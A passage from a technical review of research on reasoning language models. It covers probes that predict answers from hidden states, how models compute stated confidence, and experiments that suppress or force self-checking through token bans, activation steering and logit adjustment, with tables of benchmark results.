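On MMLU, the probe and forced answers, unlike the monitor, were often right from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's three curves rose together, as expected if the model were working out the answer in the text. The contrast between the two benchmarks is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose difference on GPQA-Diamond is about half that on MMLU.

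Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its answer is already predictable. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term does not imply deception. Part of the gap also arises because the monitor is instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe and forced answers must always favour an option.

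Larger models' answers became predictable sooner. On MMLU, average probe accuracy rose from 55 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 to 73 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that a model reasons more in the text when a question is hard for it, although some of the probes on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained poorly.

### One answer that stays and one that moves

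One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90 per cent as soon as R1 had read the prompt. But R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probability of B stayed high.

Another question asks what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted B, which fits the older Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed to C at around the same time.

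The Python question is a reason to interpret the other one cautiously. R1 rejected B after the probability of B had reached 90 per cent, so software that stopped at that threshold would have returned B. Going through the options again can therefore be a real check even when it doesn't change the answer, and most checks don't.

Stopping early still works well on average. Goodfire reports that, with a threshold of 95 per cent, R1 used 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7 per cent of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it used 33 per cent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Goodfire also notes that if accuracy is the only goal, it may be best for a model to continue even when it is confident. This is a simpler explanation for the extra tokens than a failure to use information the model already represents.

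### Do reconsiderations coincide with shifts in confidence?

If models wrote doubts purely out of habit, the doubts should be as common in confident traces as in others. Boppana and colleagues called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent throughout. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the steps where R1 or gpt-oss-120b reconsidered earlier reasoning, expressed a sudden realisation or backtracked.

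| Per 100 steps on MMLU | R1, highly confident | R1, other | gpt-oss-120b, highly confident | gpt-oss-120b, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All three | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Both models changed course about half as often per step in highly confident traces. If the overall rates in *Reasoning Theater* count every step equally, about one in seven of R1's changes of course came from a highly confident trace, and about one in ten of gpt-oss-120b's. The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that changes of course appear almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. Confident traces probably also involve easier questions, so confidence may not explain the difference.

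The timing within a trace is even less consistent. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether the model reconsidered in writing within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one. gpt-oss-120b reconsidered after 59 per cent of shifts and in 35 per cent of stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 did not reconsider more often after a shift, and gpt-oss-120b did so less often.

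It is also unclear whether written changes of direction predict later shifts in confidence. In R1, they did little to predict them. In gpt-oss-120b, they sometimes did, but the results depended heavily on the size of the shift and the number of steps. A single "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model's expected answer has just changed, although many of them in one trace suggest that the model is unsure.

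### Changes from layer to layer

The probes so far read hidden states at one layer. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) introduces GeoR, which estimates correctness from how the states change across layers, without known answers. It combines first-order changes, from one layer to the next, with second-order changes, which measure how the first-order changes vary.

Suppose a state is a single number. In one trace it goes 0, 1, 2, 3 over four layers, and in another it goes 0, 1, 0, 1. The first-order changes are 1, 1, 1 in the first trace and 1, −1, 1 in the second. The second-order changes are 0, 0 and −2, 2. Both states move the same distance at each layer, but the first ends at 3 and the second at 1. According to *The Geometry of Reasoning*, right answers tend to come with coherent paths and wrong answers with chaotic ones.

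A hard question might produce an erratic path even when the answer is right. GeoR therefore adjusts its score for difficulty using cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Across eight reasoning models and seven sets of questions, GeoR separated right from wrong answers better than earlier methods.

Related work finds similar patterns along the chain of thought. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) finds that wrong traces make little progress and keep changing direction, which it interprets as "Hesitation Loops". *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that right and wrong solutions follow similar paths at first and separate late, so a classifier can predict correctness partway through with an AUROC of up to 0.87. However, an erratic path is not the same as doubt, because the model may be confused without any internal estimate that its answer is wrong.

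Probing the changes between layers instead of the states themselves may still reduce one weakness of ordinary probes. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found that ordinary probes can rely on particular words that happen to occur with right or wrong answers, and that a classifier given only the changes relies less on those words.

### How a model produces a stated confidence

Users can also ask a model directly how confident it is. The model might work this out when it reads the request, or it might already have stored an estimate while processing its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these two explanations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. Their prompts have a line break after the answer, then the request for a rating, then a colon marking where the rating should go. The line break cannot attend to later tokens, so anything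 stored there cannot depend on the request.

They blocked attention between particular positions, 12 layers at a time, and counted how often the rating changed.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed (%) | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the question and answer | about 10 | – |
| From the colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10 | – |
| From the colon to the line break | about 21 | 30–36 |
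| From the line break to the answer | about 20 | 22–28 |

Information about confidence seems to move from the answer to the line break, and some layers later from the line break to the colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model does not appear to compute its rating from scratch. But most ratings stayed the same under every block, and with a longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect. In that case, the information may travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

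Kumaran and colleagues also copied the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the model's confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. They measured the effect of the disturbance alone by swapping states between questions with equal confidence. The state therefore carries confidence information that the model uses, not just the content of the answer. Similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results, although in Magistral the information was spread more widely across its reasoning.

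The stored signal contains more information than token probabilities. Six measures based on these probabilities explained 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings, compared with 38 per cent for the hidden state at the line break. The signal also contains more information than the model's stated confidence. In their study of error detection in the same model, Kumaran and colleagues predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would later accept as correct. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, while a probe at the line break reached 0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe also had some success at predicting which changes would be right (0.61), but stated confidence and token probabilities did not.

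Difficulty doesn't seem to explain these results, because the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of another probe, which estimated whether the model knew the answer at all. Probes on reasoning traces still need this kind of control.

### What an intervention would have to show

The same experiments show that a probe can read information from a position where the model does not use it. Probes could read Gemma's confidence from the token just after the line break, but steering, patching or swapping that token's state did not affect the rating. The same could be true of the results from Zhang and colleagues and from Boppana and colleagues, since neither group changed the hidden states that their probes read.

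Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, went a step further and changed what a model does. Gemma answered multiple-choice questions and could decline by choosing a fifth option. The researchers averaged hidden states from 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and took the difference as a direction. Adding it made Gemma decline less often, and subtracting it made Gemma decline more often. However, they selected the questions by

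margin = confidence in the best answer − confidence in declining

so the direction may partly represent a preference for answering, which would affect the result without any judgement of correctness.

The equivalent test for a reasoning model would leave the text unchanged and shift the hidden state at the end of an intermediate answer towards "wrong" along the probe's direction. If the model uses the information the probe reads, it should recheck more often and abandon more answers, and a shift towards "right" should do the opposite. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have no such effect, nor should the same shift at a neighbouring token. The shift should also stay within the range that occurs naturally.

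A stricter version would swap states between two traces on the same problem, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one, so that difficulty could not explain the result. It would also need to count rechecks that do not begin with "Wait", since a direction might only make that word more likely. The steering by Zhu and colleagues does not answer the question, because they took their direction from the moments before "wait" rather than from right and wrong answers. In the CountDown model, adding the probe's direction made the model accept some wrong results, but only in individual examples.

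An intervention can fail because the model also holds the information somewhere else. Disabling the line break in Gemma did not harm error detection, because the last token of the answer carried some of the same information. The answer often appears many times in a reasoning trace, so researchers might have to change the state at each place before concluding that the model does not use it.

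## What happens when checks are suppressed or forced?

If a model's checks improve its answers, its accuracy should fall when it checks less and rise when it checks more. Most methods that make models check less are meant to save computing time, but they also test what the checks contribute. These methods change next-token scores or hidden states, so the evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Banning the words that open a check

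In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing 17 words that often begin a reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe", "verify" and "any". They drew the list from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. At every step, they set the logits of these words to a large negative number, so the model has to continue with another word.

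| Model | Problems | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, words banned (%) | Change in tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3 | 95.5 | −30 |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | −16 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | −31 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 96.0 | −28 |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | −26 |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | −23 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 96.7 | −13 |
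| | AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | −16 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | −14 |

Accuracy held up well on these problems, but less well on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy fell by 7.3 points on EMMA-mini, a visual reasoning test, and its responses became 60 per cent shorter.

In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) repeated the ban on Qwen3-32B and got a much worse result on AIME 2025, losing 14.4 points (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 24.4). They cite another replication that lost 12 points on the same benchmark. Across seven benchmarks, they lost 2.7 points and used 20 per cent fewer tokens. Part of the disagreement may come from the list of banned tokens, because Wang and colleagues removed unsuitable tokens by hand and did not publish the final list. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

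Banning words is a poor test of checking. Wang and colleagues show a trace in which Qwen3-32B, under the ban, still finds and discards an invalid root. In Luo and Chen's runs, "Let me" became more common under the ban (6.3 uses per 1,000 tokens instead of 4.0), so the model may have started some of its checks with other words. Stable accuracy could therefore mean that the useful checks continued in different words. The ban also removes words like "but" and "any" from ordinary mathematical sentences, so a loss of accuracy could come from clumsier reasoning.

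### Steering away from reflection

A more direct method changes the hidden states instead of the vocabulary. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, split traces into steps at blank lines and counted a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". At the first token of each step, they recorded what the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer added to the hidden state. The average for reflection steps minus the average for other steps gives a direction d. While the model writes, the software changes each block's output z at the start of a step to

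z + λd

A negative λ makes reflection less likely, and a positive λ makes it more likely. The table gives averages over ten runs with λ at −0.96, 0 and +0.48.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, less reflection (%) | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Accuracy, more reflection (%) | Tokens, less reflection | Tokens, more reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | R1 distilled, 8B | 88.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 | −49% | +124% |
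| | R1 distilled, 14B | 95.1 | 95.2 | 94.8 | −43% | +185% |
| | QwQ-32B | 96.4 | 96.5 | 96.4 | −32% | +52% |
| MATH-500 | R1 distilled, 8B | 82.1 | 86.0 | 86.9 | −32% | +50% |
| | R1 distilled, 14B | 89.2 | 91.4 | 91.9 | −32% | +75% |
| | QwQ-32B | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.1 | −21% | +33% |

QwQ-32B's scores barely fell when it reflected less, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.7 points on a set of high-school computer science questions.

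However, the steering removed more than reflection. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it shortened the reasoning on GSM8K by 49 per cent, but reflection steps had made up only 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens. More than half of the removed text must therefore have been in steps that did not count as reflection. Some of it was probably recalculation that followed a "Wait" in a separate paragraph. Steering can also damage the model's reasoning. When Yan and colleagues added the direction at every token instead of once per step, accuracy fell sharply beyond a λ of about −0.2.

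They also divided the MATH-500 problems by how often the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model solved them. With less reflection, accuracy fell from 98.0 to 94.8 per cent on the easy problems, from 60.0 to 53.2 on the medium ones and from 12.5 to 12.3 on the hard ones. The easy problems made up 399 of the 500 and account for about four fifths of the lost answers. This could mean that checks mainly prevent slips on problems the model can solve. But if they used the same runs to sort the problems and to measure normal accuracy, some of the fall on easy problems would appear in any second set of runs, even without steering, because the easy group would include problems the model had solved by luck. Bad luck on the hard problems would have the opposite effect and hide a loss there.

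Yan and colleagues looked for attention heads connected with reflection by comparing each head's average output in a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 with the direction. Only a few heads pointed the same way, mostly in the later layers, and the match was largest in the last layer. Yan and colleagues suggest that these heads may control reflection, but the heads may instead only help produce "wait" after earlier layers have determined that it comes next. The main experiments changed how much the models reflected without steering the last six layers, so reflection can be altered by intervening before the layers where the match is largest. Switching off the aligned heads would test their role.

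In *Reflection Steering*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a direction like d mixes reflection with general reasoning, since the two groups of steps also differ in content, position and length. To remove noise, they first keep only the part of the direction that lies along the main ways the hidden states vary. They then subtract the part along the average of all the states, which they use to represent general reasoning. For example, if the direction is (3, 4) and the average points along (1, 0), subtracting leaves (0, 4), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1.

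With the cleaned direction d, the software changes a hidden state h to

h − (1 − α)d(h·d)

At α = 0.7, the method removes 30 per cent of the state's component along d. The state (5, 2) becomes (5, 1.4), while (5, 0) stays the same. *ReflCtrl* would shift both states by the same amount. Hu and colleagues also tested each layer separately and steered only those where reflection phrases became steadily rarer and the model did not start repeating itself.

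On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 21.8 per cent fewer tokens and lost 0.1 points of accuracy, and a statistical test put any change in accuracy within one point. Hu and colleagues had used 150 of the 500 problems to find the direction, but the result was similar on the other 350, with 23.4 per cent fewer tokens and a gain of 0.1 points. Across three Qwen models and two benchmarks, the average reduction in tokens was 16.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues chose α = 0.7 after seeing results on the tasks, so these figures may somewhat overstate the benefit.

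The average of all the states only roughly represents general reasoning, and Hu and colleagues claim only to have removed one measurable source of overlap. For the 30-billion-parameter model, they found the direction by comparing responses to prompts that encouraged reflection with responses to prompts that told the model to commit to its work. The direction may therefore partly represent the instructions in the prompts.

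### Making another round of checking less likely

Luo and Chen's own method, also called DoubtLess, can treat the same word differently before and after an answer. A small model reads the large model's chain of thought twice at every step, once after an instruction to be brief and never re-verify, and once after an instruction to double-check everything. The software adds the difference between the two sets of logits to the large model's logits:

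z = z_large + α(z_brief − z_verbose)

With temperature T, this multiplies a token's relative probability by

(p_brief / p_verbose)^(α/T)

If the small model gives "But" a probability of 0.20 after the brief instruction and 0.25 after the thorough one, the factor at Luo and Chen's settings (α = 5 and T = 0.6) is 0.8^8.3, or about 0.16. This makes "But" about six times less likely relative to a word that the small model gives the same probability after both instructions. The small model can only reorder tokens to which the large model already gave a high probability, and it does not change the large model's score for ending the chain of thought.

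On seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, Qwen3-0.6B shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-32B by 31 per cent. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 1.0. This interval allows for a small real loss, although Luo and Chen describe accuracy as unchanged. The largest fall was 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning became 46 per cent shorter. The method also shortened the reasoning of EXAONE-4.0-32B and Granite-4.2-30B on two mathematics sets, by 25 and 40 per cent, without lowering their accuracy. Adding the brief instruction to Qwen3-32B's own prompt achieved much of the same effect without the method, using 25 per cent fewer tokens and lowering accuracy by 1.0 point.

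Luo and Chen also ran a control experiment, which makes this result more informative than that of the word ban. They kept the sizes of the adjustments but assigned them to randomly chosen likely tokens. The length of the reasoning then changed by only 1 per cent, so disturbing the logits does not in itself shorten it.

Most of the missing text (65 to 89 per cent, depending on the benchmark) came after the right answer first appeared. The remaining text used "Wait" slightly more often, 3.6 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.2, so the model did fewer rounds of checking but still began them in the same way. It still made at least one useful check. On an AIME problem, the model wrongly rejected a root because its rounded value matched an excluded number, then restored it after an algebraic check showed that the exact value was allowed.

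Luo and Chen also varied the strength on AIME 2025 and tried a larger small model. They counted a run as wrong if it reached the 32,768-token limit before the reasoning ended.

| Setting | Change in tokens (%) | Accuracy (%) | Runs that reached the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −5 (more checking) | +26 | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| Unaltered | – | 72.2 | 13.3 |
| α = 2.5 | −23 | 74.4 | 4.4 |
| α = 5 | −29 | 72.2 | 1.1 |
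| α = 10 | −36 | 64.4 | 3.3 |
| α = 5, with Qwen3-1.7B | −58 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The model could do without about 30 per cent of its reasoning here, but not 60 per cent. The losses at the bottom of the table may be due to missing checks, missing derivations or general damage from a strong intervention.

### Prolonging the reasoning

The same controls can also increase checking. A negative α in DoubtLess made the reasoning 26 per cent longer and produced one more right answer in 90 runs. In *ReflCtrl*, more reflection raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points in the six comparisons above, while using 33 to 185 per cent more tokens.

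An earlier and simpler way to force a check is budget forcing, which was introduced with the s1 model in early 2025. Yan and colleagues describe it as adding or removing special tokens to lengthen or shorten the reasoning. To lengthen it, the software adds "Wait" where the model would have stopped, and the model continues. Any improvement could come from the word, which suggests a mistake, or from the extra tokens. Tsui's experiments showed that the word can matter a great deal when there is certain to be an error, but a model that has just finished a problem is often right.

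### A cue to reconsider

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* compares spontaneous shifts in reasoning with forced ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning on three tasks and tested 20 saved versions of each model at four temperatures. The tests were 130 cryptic crossword clues, the MATH-500 problems and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles to free one car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. GPT-4o counted a shift only if the model both signalled that it was reconsidering and materially changed its plan.

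| Model | Task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| | Mathematics | 2.6 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| | Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |

The very low overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces with a shift mostly reflects the mix of tasks. About 83 per cent of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without one. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not significant when the researchers compared traces on the same clue. On mathematics, traces with a shift were right less often, but comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap may be due to shifts occurring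 in attempts that were already going badly.

The shifts were not fully spontaneous either. The crossword prompt told the model to reconsider if a check failed and gave it the opening sentence for doing so. The mathematics prompt told it to check its result and repeat the steps if it found an error.

The researchers intervened directly to force a check. After the model's first answer, they queried it again under the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

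| Task | First pass (%) | Second pass (%) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.2 | 40.6 | 50,574 | 23,500 |
| Crosswords | 9.7 | 10.2 | 5,380 | 5,004 |
| Rush Hour | 0.02 | 0.04 | 100 | 58 |

On mathematics, the model corrected about 23 per cent of its wrong answers and changed about 23 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. In the terms used earlier for a second look, h and b are equal, so the cue helps only when initial accuracy is below about 50 per cent. On crosswords, the model corrected 7 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 62 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose slightly only because so few answers were right to begin with.

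A fresh attempt under unchanged conditions would not explain the gain on mathematics. It would be right 32 per cent of the time on average, like the first, and would lose as many correct answers as it gained. The gains were more than twice the losses, so something about the second pass helped. This may have been the request to reconsider, but there are other possible explanations. The prompt limits a response to 750 tokens, so if the first attempt stayed in view, the second gave the model twice as many tokens to work with. The cue also ends with an instruction to think step by step, which can improve an answer without any checking. The main comparison cannot separate these explanations because it has no second pass without the cue.

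### What entropy adds

The researchers expected reconsideration to help most when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The researchers averaged entropy over each response and compared the most uncertain fifth of responses with the rest. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's traces with a spontaneous shift were less accurate than those without one in both groups, by 7.4 points in the most uncertain fifth and 22.9 points in the rest.

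The forced cue improved accuracy more in the most uncertain fifth. This would happen even if entropy had no special connection with checking, because uncertain answers are more often wrong. If a second pass corrects 23 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 23 per cent of right ones (h and b both at 0.23), it raises accuracy by 18 points when 10 per cent of first answers are right, but by only 5 points when 40 per cent are. A developer could still use entropy to decide when to ask for a second pass, since it can be measured without knowing the correct answer.

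Evidence on whether uncertainty also makes a model start checking varies with where researchers measure the uncertainty. In the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1, Yan and colleagues found higher entropy just before reflections than before other steps (0.73 against 0.60). *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* measured entropy across whole responses and found that higher entropy went with more shifts on crosswords but fewer on mathematics. A brief rise before a check can disappear in an average over a long response.

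### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppressing checks often leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but forcing Qwen2.5-1.5B to take a second look raised its accuracy on mathematics by eight points. The results differ partly because the models do. The reasoning models in the suppression studies already check at length, so they can lose some repeated checks with little effect, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote short solutions, rarely changed its approach and got most problems wrong.

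The suppression results are also consistent with some checks being useful. *First Try Matters* found that everything eight reasoning models wrote after their first answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points. Without that text, the models should therefore lose only a few points, even if all of those points came from real corrections. On AIME 2025, DoubtLess halved the text after the right answer first appeared. If that also halved the benefit, the expected loss would be 0.7 to 1.8 points, well within the uncertainty of Luo and Chen's results. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, interrupting every recheck lowered scores by a similar amount in three of the models.

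Luo and Chen's results for single problems show how gains on some problems can offset losses on others. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B was right in 65 of 90 runs both with and without DoubtLess, but not on the same problems. With DoubtLess, it gave six fewer right answers across three problems and six more across five others. With three runs per problem, much of this is chance. One problem stands out because the model solved it in all three runs without DoubtLess and in none with it. The model solved the same problem once with the word ban, once with the brief prompt, and twice in the control with random adjustments. This is what one would expect if the problem needed a check that shorter reasoning leaves out, but one problem picked out afterwards from 30 is weak evidence.

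The token limit may hide further losses. Twelve of the unaltered model's 90 runs reached the limit and counted as wrong, compared with one run under DoubtLess. On four of the five problems that improved, the unaltered model had averaged more than 21,000 tokens. Some of the gains may therefore come from runs that now finished in time, and those gains could offset answers lost because the model skipped a check. Luo and Chen found a similar effect in a programming agent. Without intervention, the agent used up its budget in 16 to 20 per cent of turns and wrote no program, and shortening its reasoning raised the pass rate by 2.0 points.

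### Comparisons with equal token budgets

Researchers could separate the effect of checking from that of extra computation by stopping a model at its first answer and continuing from that point in several ways, each with the same number of additional tokens. In one condition they would add "Wait" or a cue to reconsider, and in another a neutral phrase that only invites the model to continue. A third condition would use the tokens for new attempts and take a vote. If the neutral phrase helped as much as the cue, extra computation would be the likelier explanation for the improvement. If new attempts helped more, checking would be a poor use of the tokens even if it corrected some errors.

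Experiments that suppress checks need a control that removes the same number of tokens from parts of the reasoning that are not checks. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of steering at equal length and found that steering once per step preserved accuracy better than steering at every token. Both methods act on reflection, so the comparison shows which one harms accuracy less, but not how much the checks contributed to it.

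Such experiments should set the token limit high enough that few runs reach it, and report separately how many wrong answers each condition corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. They also need many more problems than one year of AIME provides. Luo and Chen used 528 problems with three runs each, and their interval still extends almost two points either way. Halving that interval would take about four times as many problems.
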